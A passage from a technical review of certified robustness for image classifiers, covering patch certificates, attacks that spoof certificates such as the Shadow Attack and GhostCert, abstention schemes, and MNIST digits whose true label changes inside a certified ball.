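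Chiang and colleagues trained on only a few patch positions at a time, because training their largest network on all of them would have taken almost 15 days. They chose the positions either at random or with a second network that predicted where a patch would do the most damage. Certification still checked every position. Their best CIFAR-10 network was certifiably correct on 30.3% of test images for 5 by 5 patches and classified 47.8% of unaltered images correctly. They did not expect the method to work on ImageNet.

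### A vote over bands

A patch can touch only part of an image, so a classifier that looks at one part at a time will often not see it. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, turned this into a certificate:

1. Hide the whole image except for a vertical band a few columns wide.
2. Let a base classifier, trained on such bands, vote for a class.
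3. Repeat this with the band starting at every column, wrapping around at the edge, and return the class with the most votes.

A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide, so it has 32 bands. If each band is 4 columns wide, a patch 5 columns wide touches at most 4 + 5 − 1 = 8 of them. The attacker can move up to 8 votes from the leading class to a rival. This shrinks the lead by at most 16, so a lead of more than 16 votes is safe. If "cat" has 22 votes and "dog" has 4, the worst patch leaves 14 against 12, and the answer is still "cat". With 20 votes against 6, a patch could leave 12 against 14 and change the answer to "dog".

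Levine and Feizi had earlier certified classifiers against changes to any small set of pixels, by classifying images from only a few randomly chosen pixels at a time. That defence did poorly against patches because scattered pixels are more likely than a block of adjacent pixels to include part of a patch. For a 3 by 3 patch in an 8 by 8 image, four scattered pixels include part of the patch 46% of the time, while a 2 by 2 block overlaps it 25% of the time. Images are also easier to classify from adjacent pixels than from scattered ones.

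The bands are few enough that the classifier can count every vote instead of sampling, so the certificate holds with certainty. A CIFAR-10 image takes 32 runs of the network, instead of the 10,000 to 100,000 the random method used. For 5 by 5 patches on CIFAR-10, the band vote certified 57.6% of images and classified 83.8% of unaltered images correctly. For 42 by 42 patches on ImageNet, it certified only 13.9% and classified 44.6% of unaltered images correctly.

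### Vision transformers

The vote depends on how well the base classifier recognises an object from a narrow strip. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) kept the vote but replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into small squares and compares them all with one another at every layer. It can skip the hidden squares, which saves computation, and its first layer can already combine information from anywhere in the visible strip.

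The ImageNet experiments used bands 19 pixels wide on images 224 pixels wide. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the image, touches up to 50 of the 224 bands, so the winning class needs a lead of more than 100 votes for the prediction to be certified. The largest transformer reached 38.3% certified accuracy and 69.3% accuracy on unaltered images. A convolutional network, ResNet-50, reached 18.3% and 51.5% with the same bands. Using only every tenth band cut the time for 1,024 images from 31.5 to 3.2 seconds, and the transformer still reached 36.9% certified accuracy. An ordinary ResNet-50 takes 0.67 seconds.

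### Covering the patch with masks

The classifier loses less information if it hides a small region and keeps the rest. *PatchCleanser* (2021) introduced a defence that does this with any classifier. It starts with a set of square masks, placed so that at least one of them covers the whole patch wherever the patch is. The defence then works as follows:

1. Classify the image under each mask separately. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
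2. Otherwise, take each mask whose answer differs from the majority. Add every other mask in turn, and return the mask's answer if it never changes.
3. If no such answer survives, return the majority answer.

The certificate requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under each mask alone and each pair of masks. When a mask covers the patch, the attacked image is identical to the clean image under that mask, so its label is correct and stays correct when a second mask is added. A wrong label under another mask changes when the covering mask is added, so it cannot pass the second step. If the majority label were wrong, the label under the covering mask would differ from it and pass the second step. The defence therefore always returns the correct label.

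Masks can hide the feature that identifies an object. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied the defence to German traffic signs. For a 5 by 5 patch on a 32 by 32 image, they used 36 masks of 9 by 9 pixels, requiring 666 checks per image. With ordinary training, the defence certified 1.7% of signs for a small network and 4.8% for a ResNet-50 that used larger images. The small network failed on all 651 speed-limit signs in the test because 30, 50 and 80 signs look alike when a mask hides the digits.

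Training the classifiers on signs covered by pairs of these masks raised the certified share to 53.5% and 60.0%. For the ResNet-50, accuracy on unaltered signs fell from 96.1% to 93.7% with the defence on. The study tested 2,000 signs and trained each network once. Better training cannot fix every failure, because a large enough patch would hide the digits from people too.

### The best patch certificates of 2025 and 2026

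The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet for square patches of three sizes. Salman and colleagues give the figures for both band votes. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives those for its own method and for PatchCleanser. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives those for PatchCURE, a later masking defence designed to run faster than PatchCleanser.

| Defence | Unaltered images | Patch of 1% | Patch of 2% | Patch of 3% |
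|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band vote, Levine and Feizi's version | 44.4% | 17.7% | 14.0% | 11.2% |
| Band vote, vision transformer | 69.3% | 43.8% | 38.3% | 34.3% |
| PatchCURE | 81.4% | – | 53.4% | – |
| PatchCleanser, vision transformer | 83.9% | 66.4% | 62.1% | 59.0% |
| CertMask, vision transformer | 84.5% | 77.6% | 75.5% | 74.0% |

PatchCleanser's accuracy on unaltered images is within a percentage point of the 84.8% that Lyu and colleagues report for the same transformer with no defence. On ImageNet, patch certification therefore lowers ordinary accuracy much less than Lipschitz certification does.

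CertMask's higher figures need caution because its published proofs establish that the masks cover every patch often enough, but not that the vote returns the correct label. The method uses only one round of masking, with masks that cover every possible patch exactly six times. If the predictions differ and one class has exactly six votes, it returns that class. Otherwise it returns the majority class. This rule fails if the six covering masks and one other mask give the correct label while all the rest give the same wrong label. The correct label then has seven votes instead of six, so the method returns the majority class, which is wrong. Until a proof rules out such cases, PatchCleanser's 62.1% is the safer figure for a 2% patch.

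A weaker guarantee makes larger patches easier to certify. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) proves only that the correct label stays among the classifier's top k labels. At a patch size of 96 pixels, it certified 29.9% to 57.3% of samples, depending on the setting.

### Patches that break the assumptions

Patch certificates usually assume a single patch with a known shape and maximum size, and no change to the rest of the image.

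Some defences lose their whole guarantee when the patch is slightly too large. *PatchGuard* (2020) limits how much of the image affects each internal feature, then masks suspicious features. Salman and colleagues list it at 26.0% certified accuracy on ImageNet for patches covering 2% of the image, but the network set up for that size certifies nothing against larger ones. The band vote weakens gradually, because widening the patch by one column affects only one more band.

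However, the band vote is very sensitive to the patch's shape. If the attacker rearranges the 25 pixels of a 5 by 5 patch into a horizontal line, the line touches 28 of the 32 bands. A safe lead would have to exceed 56 votes, which is impossible with 32 bands. A vertical line of 25 pixels touches only four bands, so it is easier to certify than the square.

Chiang and colleagues computed new certificates for their networks trained on square patches, this time against other shapes with 25 pixels. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 30.3% for squares, 30.1% for diamonds, 29.0% for lines and 25.1% for the worst rectangles. On MNIST, it fell from 59.7% for squares to 32.4% for lines. Training for squares gave some robustness to other shapes, but each shape needed its own certificate. The eyeglass frames in the face recognition attack would be even harder to certify against, since they cover more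 than twice the area of the largest patches in the table and stretch across the face.

Two separate patches are harder to certify against than one patch of the same total area. In the CIFAR-10 band vote, two 5 by 5 patches can touch 16 bands, which could turn even a unanimous vote into a tie. One option discussed in *PatchGuard* is to treat both patches as one large region, but if they are far apart the region becomes too large to certify well. PatchCleanser can handle two patches by using every combination of two masks instead of single masks. It certified 89.2% of 500 images from ImageNette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet, against two patches each covering 1% of the image. Zhou and colleagues found that two newer methods, PatchCURE and a band-vote method, could not certify a single image of 224 by 224 pixels against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels or more.

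A patch certificate also gives no protection against small changes to the whole image, which can affect every band or masked copy at once. Levine and Feizi attacked their patch-certified CIFAR-10 network with L-infinity changes and found it somewhat less accurate than an undefended network.

Masking certificates also assume that the image is clean when the defence computes the certificate, but in use the image may already carry a patch. PatchCleanser and PatchCURE can often recover the correct label from such an image, but they cannot certify it. Without access to the true label, the defence has to check that every masked copy gets the same label as the unmasked image. If the patch has changed that label, the copy whose mask covers the patch will be labelled differently. When Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet images with 32 by 32 patches, PatchCURE still labelled 62.2% correctly but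 certified none.

The paper's own method, MRCert, uses up to four masks at once to determine whether the image already contains a patch, then applies a different test in each case. It certified 35.1% of the successfully attacked images for 16 by 16 patches and 24.8% for 32 by 32 patches. But its certified accuracy on clean images was lower than PatchCURE's, at 57.8% instead of 63.5% for the smaller patches and 39.5% instead of 53.4% for the larger ones. The guarantee still assumes that the input is either a clean image or a clean image with one patch added.

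## Wrong labels that come with a certificate

Researchers usually compute certificates for clean test images. A deployed classifier has to compute them for whatever image it receives, which an attacker may already have altered. If the alteration caused a wrong label, the certificate guarantees that small further changes will not correct it.

A wrong answer can have a certificate because a certified radius is only a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input that gets a different answer, whether or not the current answer is right. In the toy example, the classifier correctly answers A at (0.6, 0.2), with an L-infinity radius of 0.12. The swapped picture (0.2, 0.6) also belongs to class A, but the classifier answers B with a score of −1.4, so the radius there is 1.4 / 5 = 0.28, more than twice the radius for the correct answer.

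To get a certificate for a wrong label, an attacker has to change the image by at least the sum of the certified radii of the original and altered images. Otherwise the two certified balls would overlap, and the classifier would have to give the same point two different labels. In the toy example, the swap has size 0.4, which is exactly 0.12 + 0.28. The larger the radius an attacker wants for the wrong label, the more the image has to change.

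Stable wrong answers also occur without an attacker. When Cohen and colleagues ran their smoothed ImageNet classifier with 100 noisy copies per image, it labelled 65% of test images correctly and 23% wrongly, and abstained on 12%. It was wrong on about a quarter of the images it labelled. More sampling would not have helped, since the winning class on those images was almost always the same with 100,000 copies.

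A large average certified radius doesn't show that a classifier is accurate, either. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) proved in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large one. Suppose a classifier labels every picture "cat" but only a tenth of the test pictures show cats, so nine in ten of its labels are wrong. Noise never changes its answer, so raising the noise level σ increases its certified radius without limit. With 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, the average radius over the whole test set is about 0.19 at σ = 0.5 and 1.9 at σ = 5.

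### The Shadow Attack

An ordinary attack can stop as soon as the predicted label changes. That leaves the image close to the decision boundary, where its certified radius is nearly zero or a smoothed classifier abstains. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) introduces the Shadow Attack, which is designed to push an image well past the boundary, so that it receives a wrong label with a large certified radius and still looks like the original.

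The attack sets no limit on the Lp size of the change. Instead, it penalises features of the change that people would notice. For a chosen wrong class, it searches for the change δ that minimises

L(δ) + λ₁·TV(δ) + λ₂·C(δ) + λ₃·D(δ).

The first term, L, is small when the classifier gives the wrong class with a strong certificate. The λ values set the weight of three penalties:

- TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels of the change. It is small when the change is smooth.
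- C grows with the average size of the change in the red, green and blue channels. Without it, the attack could add the same amount to every pixel, because a uniform change has no total variation.
- D grows with the differences between the changes to the three channels. It is small when pixels become lighter or darker but keep their colour balance. In a stricter version of the attack, all three channels receive the same change, so D is always zero.

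These penalties allow very large changes. For example, a change could darken the left edge of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1, brighten the right edge by 0.1 and vary evenly in between. Its L2 size would be about 3.3, far above a typical certified radius of 0.5, but its total variation would be only 6.4 per channel. A checkerboard of lighter and darker pixels with the same L2 size has a total variation of about 236 per channel. Smoothed classifiers are also especially sensitive to changes with low spatial frequency, like the first one.

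Against a smoothed classifier, L is the average error relative to the wrong class over 400 noisy copies of the image. The certified radius depends on how many copies receive the same label, so the attack has to get nearly all of them classified as the wrong class. It takes 300 gradient steps for each wrong class it tries and keeps the best result. In one example, a smoothed ImageNet classifier labelled a black swan as a hook, with a large certified radius.

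### The radii of attacked images

Ghiasi and colleagues attacked images on which the smoothed classifier had not abstained. The version of the attack with three separate channels always produced a wrong label, and the stricter version did so 98.5% of the time. The table compares the mean certified radii of natural and attacked images.

| Test set | σ | Natural images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
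| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

The paper states that attacked images received larger radii on average than natural ones across networks and noise levels. This is true on CIFAR-10, but not on ImageNet at the two higher noise levels. At σ = 0.5, the mean radius was 0.38 for attacked images and 0.61 for natural ones. Trying only ten target classes to save computation may have weakened the ImageNet attack.

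This difference affects whether a small certified radius can help identify an attack. If the radii roughly follow bell curves with the reported means and spreads, a system that accepts only answers with a radius of at least 0.5 would accept about 69% of natural images and 26% of attacked ones on ImageNet at σ = 0.5, so the radius would help somewhat in screening out attacks. On CIFAR-10 at the same noise level, the system would accept about 45% of natural images and 86% of attacked ones.

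Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier narrowed the gap, but attacked images still had a larger mean radius than natural ones. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, a SmoothAdv classifier gave natural images a mean radius of 0.60 and attacked images 0.65. Ghiasi and colleagues attribute the larger natural radii under adversarial training partly to "excessive invariance", meaning that the classifier responds too little to changes in the image.

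They show many of the attacked images but report no test in which people labelled them or compared them with the originals. The claim that the true label stayed the same therefore depends on the penalties and the published examples.

### Spoofing interval bounds

The same paper attacked 34 CIFAR-10 networks that had L-infinity certificates. Zhang and colleagues had trained the networks with CROWN-IBP, a method based on interval bound propagation. For these networks, the first term of the attack's objective came from their training objective, which rewards tight bounds on the output. The attack therefore searched for an image where the bounds proved that the wrong label was stable. Searching only for a wrong label produced weaker certificates and raised the attack's failure rate by roughly half.

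The table shows average results for each group of networks, calculated from the paper's error rates.

| L-infinity radius | Networks | Natural images, right label and certificate | Attacked images, wrong label and certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 9 small | 42.5% | 46.1% |
| 2/255 | 8 large | 46.1% | 50.2% |
| 8/255 | 9 small | 27.9% | 33.1% |
| 8/255 | 8 large | 28.8% | 32.7% |

The paper's text reports that attacked images received certificates "roughly 15%" of the time at radius 2/255, but its table lists average attack failure rates of 53.9% and 49.8%. An attack fails if the image keeps its correct label or receives no certificate, so the average success rates were about 46% and 50%. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. The 15% may come from an earlier experiment, and the table is the better guide because it gives separate results for each group of networks.

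On average, these networks certified wrong labels on attacked images more often than they certified correct labels on natural images. They may have mislabeled some of the images even before the attack, because they were not very accurate and the figures do not separate new errors from old ones.

### GhostCert

The changes made by the Shadow Attack are smooth, but they are large and cover the whole image. Vo, Haq and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defenses with Ghost Certificates*, asked whether smaller changes could also produce spoofed certificates. Their attack, GhostCert, alters only the parts of an image that matter most to the classifier:

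1. Divide the image into regions along natural outlines, using a segmentation program called Segment Anything.
2. Calculate which pixels most influence the classifier's answer, and score each region by how much it overlaps with them.
3. Combine the highest-scoring regions into a mask.
4. Add a change inside the mask to many noisy copies of the image, and adjust it step by step to increase the classifier's average error. After each step, scale the change back to a fixed L2 budget.

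Vo and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the network and its noise level, and they limited the size of the change to 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. A change of size 4 spread evenly over an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels would alter each value by about 2.6 of 255 brightness steps, and one of size 10 by about 6.6. GhostCert changes only part of the picture, so its changes are stronger than this where they occur.

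For one image with a certified radius of 0.40, the older Shadow Attack spoofed a radius of 1.14 with a change of size 13.3, while GhostCert spoofed a larger radius, 1.23, with a smaller change, of size 4. Any attack that spoofs a radius of 1.23 on this image needs a change of at least 0.40 + 1.23 = 1.63. A radius of 1.23 is the most that a vote over 1,000 noisy copies can certify at σ = 0.5, so perhaps every copy received the wrong label.

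Vo and colleagues tested three kinds of smoothed ImageNet classifier, with 100 correctly classified images for each network and noise level. Against an ensemble of three networks at σ = 0.25, GhostCert succeeded almost 100% of the time when any wrong answer counted, while the Shadow Attack levelled off at about 40%. The formal definition of success only required an image to lose the certificate for its original class. Abstentions would therefore count too, so almost 100% is an upper limit on the share of spoofed certificates. In a stricter test that required a certificate for one particular wrong class, GhostCert succeeded on over 80% of images at the same noise level, and the Shadow Attack on just over 20%.

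The third classifier was DensePure, which cleans each noisy copy with a diffusion model before a transformer classifies it. GhostCert succeeded on 30% to 100% of images and the Shadow Attack on 30% to 65%, depending on the budget and noise level. GhostCert's spoofed radii were similar to the Shadow Attack's or slightly smaller. Vo and colleagues still rate DensePure as the most effective of the three defences.

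More noise made spoofing harder. Against the ensemble at σ = 0.5, GhostCert produced wrong labels with certified radii that matched or exceeded those of the original images, but at σ = 1.0, every attack produced smaller radii than the originals.

It is less clear whether people would notice the changes. Online workers who saw a GhostCert image next to a Shadow Attack image picked GhostCert's as more natural 74% of the time at budget 2, and between 58% and 69% of the time at larger budgets. Unlike the participants in Song and colleagues' study of generated digits, they did not compare attacked images with untouched ones. The result therefore shows that GhostCert's changes are less conspicuous than the Shadow Attack's, but not that they are invisible.

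### Using the radius to find smaller changes

The radius can also help an attacker who does not need a strong certificate for the wrong label. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Et Tu Certifications*, built an attack that uses the certified radius at every step to find a small change that alters the answer. It has two stages:

1. While the answer is still the original one, no step shorter than the certified radius can change it. The attack therefore takes a slightly longer step, in the direction that most quickly closes the gap between the two leading classes.
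2. Once the answer has changed, the new image has a certified radius of its own, and every image within that distance receives the same wrong answer. The attack can therefore step back towards the original by almost the full radius without losing the error, and repeat this until little is left to gain.

The toy example illustrates the second stage. Suppose the attacker has brightened the second pixel of (0.6, 0.2) to get (0.6, 0.6). The score is now −0.6, so the classifier wrongly answers B, with a radius of 0.12. Reducing the second pixel by that radius, to 0.48, cannot change the answer, and it cuts the size of the change from 0.4 to 0.28. The radius at the new point is 0.048, so the attacker can reduce the pixel again, to 0.432, which leaves a change of 0.232. With further steps, the change approaches 0.2, the smallest change to that pixel that reaches the boundary.

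Cullen, Liu and colleagues compared their attack with PGD and others on smoothed classifiers. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, their attack and PGD each succeeded on just over 90% of images. The median L2 size of a successful change was 0.83 for their attack and 0.92 for PGD, and their attack took about half a second per image, compared with two seconds for PGD. On ImageNet the medians were 1.14 and 2.05, but their attack succeeded on only 63% of images, compared with 82% for PGD. Each median covers only the images on which that attack succeeded, so part of the ImageNet difference may arise because their attack succeeded on easier images.

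Cullen, Liu and colleagues recommend keeping certificates confidential. Hiding the radius alone is not enough, because anyone who knows the vote shares and has even a rough estimate of σ can recalculate it. A system would have to release only the predicted class. Even then, an attacker with a copy of the network could compute the radius directly, and an attacker without one could train a substitute. Secrecy would make the attack harder, but they did not test how much protection it gives. It would also prevent outside users from seeing the certificate that is supposed to reassure them.

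### What a user can conclude from a certificate

Cullen and colleagues argue in their position paper that certificates do not yet make a model secure, partly because a classifier can certify an attacked image as well as a clean one, so a certificate doesn't help a user tell them apart. They add that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certification schemes, and that calling robustness guaranteed creates expectations that are themselves a security risk.

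Ghiasi and colleagues and Vo and colleagues both say that spoofed certificates remain technically correct, since no image within the stated radius receives a different label. Voracek and Hein (2023), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, constructed a different kind of failure, a false certificate. Rounding errors led to a certified radius of 1.26, although an adversarial example lay at a distance of 0.8.

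The disagreement is about what follows from a true certificate, and loose descriptions cause some of the confusion. The Shadow Attack paper opens by describing certificates as "a rigorous guarantee that the input is not adversarially manipulated", but later limits the guarantee, correctly, to manipulations within the certified radius. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes certificates as guarantees that a prediction stays the same within a predefined set. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) begins with a similar definition, but then gives the example of an input that is "correctly classified" under every allowed change. That stronger claim requires the true label, which a classifier in use does not have.

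Cullen, Liu and colleagues warn that such descriptions could give people outside the field a false sense of security. This is plausible, but they did not test how users interpret certificates.

Mangal, Leino and colleagues give the most detailed defence of norm-ball certificates in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023). They regard resistance to small changes as necessary but not sufficient for safety-critical uses. They also doubt that anyone can define "looks the same to a person" precisely enough for a proof. A second neural network could be used to measure similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once.

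They also prove a guarantee for a whole population of images. If a classifier has a certified accuracy of 60% at radius 0.5, no attacker limited to changes of that size can push its accuracy below 60%. Spoofing does not weaken this guarantee, which assumes that images of different classes lie at least twice the radius apart and that the true label stays constant within the radius of each image.

A user cannot tell from a guarantee about a population whether one particular answer is right. Mangal and colleagues consider a system that answers for a new image only when it can certify a radius of at least ε, and otherwise abstains. They prove that whenever the system answers, the image "is not an adversarial example". If an attacker changed the image by at most ε, the original lies within ε of the image the system received. The certificate guarantees the same answer everywhere within that distance,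 so the original would have received the same answer.

The conclusion is only that the answer matches the one for the original image, which may itself be wrong, and it holds only if the attacker moved the image by at most ε. In the toy example, a system with ε = 0.1 would accept the swapped picture (0.2, 0.6), because its radius for the wrong answer is 0.28. The original is 0.4 away, so the theorem does not apply. The Shadow Attack and GhostCert exploit the same gap, and the system cannot measure how far an attacker moved the image because it does not have the original. A certificate is therefore good evidence that a small change did not cause the answer, but it doesn't show that the answer is correct.

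### Abstaining

Refusing to answer without a certificate makes an attack harder, because the attacker has to move the image by at least its original radius plus ε. But it also gives the attacker another goal, since forcing a system to abstain can be harmful in itself. In one set of GhostCert tests, against a single smoothed network at σ = 0.5, a budget of 2 was usually too small to spoof a certificate for the chosen class, but the classifier abstained on 84% of images. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge this risk and note that a failed check provides no guarantee.

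The check also has to be fast enough to run on every input. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* uses 2,000 runs of the network per image in its randomized smoothing comparison, and notes that much of this computation is wasted because most inputs are clean. The paper proposes checks that need less computation and limit how often certification fails over many inputs, instead of giving a proof for each one. Mangal and colleagues prefer Lipschitz certificates for this purpose because the Lipschitz constant can be calculated in advance.

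Other systems abstain when the classifier seems uncertain. *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (2024) notes that researchers can usually test such systems only against known attacks, so a stronger attack may defeat them. It combines uncertainty estimates with randomized smoothing to provide a guarantee. Requiring high confidence would not by itself stop the Shadow Attack, which is designed to make the classifier assign the same wrong class to nearly all noisy copies of the input.

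Abstaining can improve accuracy only slightly. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) let an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network abstain on the 2% of test images with the most uncertain labels. Accuracy under attack rose from 59.5% to 60.4%, close to the maximum of 60.7% at that abstention rate. The network would have to abstain far more often to remove most of the errors.

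A system that always abstains makes no errors under attack but is useless, so *Playing it Safe* (2019) counts an abstention on an ordinary image as an error. In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) proved for a two-class problem that, beyond a certain point, greater robustness always reduces performance on unaltered inputs, however the designer chooses when to abstain.

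One abstention scheme does have a proof that covers changes of unlimited size. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) studies a classifier that compares an image's internal features with those of its training images and answers only when it finds a close enough match. An attacker can change the features by any amount, but only along a randomly chosen set of directions. Most of these changes move the features away from every training image, so the classifier abstains, and the chance of a wrong answer shrinks quickly as the required match becomes closer. The proof does not cover the Shadow Attack or GhostCert, because they optimize their directions to cause as much damage as possible.

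## Digits whose true label changes inside the certified ball

Rotation, fog, patches and the Shadow Attack all move an image out of the certified ball around the original. An attacker can also stay inside the ball and change what the image shows. The certificate then guarantees that the classifier keeps its old answer, which is now wrong. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues did this with handwritten digits in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). One network they attacked was proven at least 87% accurate on MNIST under any change of L-infinity size up to 0.4. When one of the researchers redrew test digits by hand within that limit, the network agreed with people on only 12% of them.

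### Invariance adversarial examples

Let f(x) be the classifier's answer for an image x, and O(x) the label that people give it, with O(x) = ⊥ if they see no digit. Starting from a correctly classified image x, an invariance adversarial example within radius ε is an image x* that meets three conditions:

- f(x*) = f(x), so the classifier's answer stays the same;
- O(x*) ≠ O(x) and O(x*) ≠ ⊥, so people see a different digit rather than an unreadable picture;
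- ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε, so the change stays within the stated size.

The idea comes from *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), whose definition had no size limit, so one image could be both kinds of adversarial example. If a classifier labels a slightly altered 3 as an 8, that image is a sensitivity adversarial example of the original 3 and an invariance adversarial example of every 8 that the classifier labels correctly. The third condition prevents an attacker from succeeding simply by finding any mislabeled digit.

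*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an early version of this work by the same five researchers, describes a classifier that first turns every pixel above 0.5 white and every other pixel black. Most MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so this step costs little accuracy, and hardly any change smaller than 0.5 survives it. The classifier is therefore very robust in the L-infinity norm. But the step also erases an extra stroke of brightness 0.4 drawn on the black background, which a person can see, so a 1 and a 4 can become identical.

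The paper's other example shows that testing for one kind of error can miss the other. The task is to tell apart points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. The classifier measures a point's distance from the centre but ignores ten of the coordinates, and it is still right on nearly 100% of random test points. An attacker can take a point on the inner sphere and increase the ignored coordinates until it lies on the outer sphere. The true label changes but the classifier's answer doesn't, so this is an invariance adversarial example. Starting from the outer sphere, an attacker can shrink the other 490 coordinates and increase the ignored ones so that the point stays on that sphere. The classifier's answer changes but the true label doesn't, so this is a sensitivity adversarial example. Sensitivity attacks always fail from the inner sphere, and invariance attacks always fail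 from the outer one.

### Redrawing a digit automatically

Tramèr and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would make people see another digit. They searched among real digits, because a slightly rotated 3 from the training set is almost certainly still a 3. For the L0 norm, which counts changed pixels, the search works as follows:

1. Take the training images of all other digits, leaving out the least typical 20%. Rotate them by up to 20°, shift them by up to six pixels, slant them by up to 20% and resize them by up to 50%.
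2. Pick the version closest to the original image. For an 8, this might be a 3 whose strokes mostly coincide with those of the 8.
3. Mark every pixel that differs by more than 0.5 between the two images, and group the marked pixels into clusters.
4. Apply every possible combination of clusters to the original. Three clusters give eight candidates, ranging from no change to the full change.
5. Use a generative model to estimate how plausible each candidate is as a picture of the new digit, and choose among the candidates by this score.

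The last three steps halve the number of changed pixels on average. For example, erasing part of the left side of an 8 is enough to turn it into a 3, and the other differences between the two images don't matter.

The toy classifier shows the same effect. The picture (0.6, 0.2) belongs to class A because it has a pixel above 0.55. Suppose the closest picture of class B is (0.5, 0.1). Both pixels differ by 0.1, but dimming only the first gives (0.5, 0.2), which also belongs to class B.

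The L-infinity version is simpler, because every pixel has its own allowance and there is no need to economise. It picks a target digit t of a suitable class (for a 1, either a 7 or a 4) and moves each pixel towards it by at most ε:

x*ᵢ = xᵢ + (tᵢ − xᵢ), with the bracket cut off at −ε and ε.

With ε = 0.4, a black pixel that is white in the target becomes 0.4, and a white pixel that is black in the target becomes 0.6.

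Neither version uses a classifier, so one set of labelled images can test any number of networks. This is useful because human labels are expensive. But an attack designed for a particular network might find more errors.

### What people saw

Tramèr and colleagues ran each automated attack on 100 random test images. One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand, using an editor that kept each change within the size limit. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. The researchers counted a label as changed if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a new digit.

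| Attack | Images with a changed label |
|---|---|
| L0, automated (median of 25 pixels changed) | 55% |
| L-infinity 0.3, automated | 21% |
| L-infinity 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L-infinity 0.4, automated | 37% |
| L-infinity 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The labellers were reliable. They all gave the same answer on 98 of 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% of them agreed on the other two.

Some of the figures for the automated attacks probably rest on a looser rule than the 70% threshold. For the L0 attack, the 2020 paper lists 55 changed labels, 34 unchanged and 18 without a consensus, a total of 107 when there were only 100 images. Jacobsen and colleagues had given 48, 34 and 18. For L-infinity 0.3, they counted 14 changed labels at the 70% threshold, but their table also gives 21%. The higher numbers may count every image for which the most common answer was a new digit. Tramèr and colleagues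 used that rule to select images for testing other networks.

The success rate of hand-made perturbations rose from 26% at radius 0.3 to 88% at radius 0.4, probably because of contrast. At 0.3, a new stroke on a black background can reach a brightness of only 0.3, while an old white stroke can't drop below 0.7. At 0.4 the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, so new strokes can look almost as bright as old ones, and an unwanted stroke nearly disappears if the background around it is also brightened. At 0.5, a perturbation can turn the whole image a uniform grey.

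### The network certified at radius 0.4

The certified network came from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019). Their training method, CROWN-IBP, also produced the L-infinity networks that the Shadow Attack spoofed. It passes intervals forward through the network, then works backwards from the output with straight-line bounds, which keep some of the dependence between values. In the earlier example with u = x1 + x2 and v = x1 − x2, working backwards combines the layers first, which reduces u − v to 2·x2 and avoids the overly wide interval.

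At an L-infinity radius of 0.4, Zhang and colleagues certified 87.3% to 87.9% of the MNIST test images, depending on the training settings. Their networks misclassified 1.8% to 2.8% of the unaltered images and 9.5% to 10.4% under a PGD attack. The certified percentages were therefore close to the highest possible by the usual measure, which compares the prediction for each attacked image with the image's original label.

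Tramèr and colleagues ran the trained network on all 100 automatically altered images at radius 0.4. It gave the original label on 96% of them, as expected from the certificate, but its output matched the human label on only 63%. (The paper's introduction gives 60%, but 63% is consistent with the labelling study, where 37% of labels changed.) On the digits altered by hand, it matched the human label 12% of the time, close to the 10% expected from random guessing.

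These two scores reflect the attacks more than the network. A network that never changed its answer would score 63% on the automated images and 12% on the handmade ones, because those are the shares whose true label stayed the same. The certified network departed from the original label on only four images in total, so it was right on at most four of the 37 automated images whose true label changed.

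The proof is correct. It shows that f(x′) equals the original label y for every x′ in the ball, whereas a user wants f(x′) = O(x′) for every x′ that people can label. If the ball contains even one image of another digit, no classifier can meet both conditions, and the certified classifier must mislabel that image, as in the toy example.

At radius 0.4, the true label changes inside the certified ball for most MNIST digits. About 87% of test images have a certificate, and if the handmade set is representative, about 88% can be changed into a different digit within that radius. At least 75% of test images must then belong to both groups, and for each of them the certificate guarantees that the classifier makes an error somewhere inside the ball.

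The 87% and the 12% can be compared directly because both are shares of MNIST test images, unlike the figures for Song and colleagues' generated digits. Mangal and colleagues' population guarantee does not apply to MNIST at a radius of 0.4, because the true label can change within that radius.

### Undefended and adversarially trained networks

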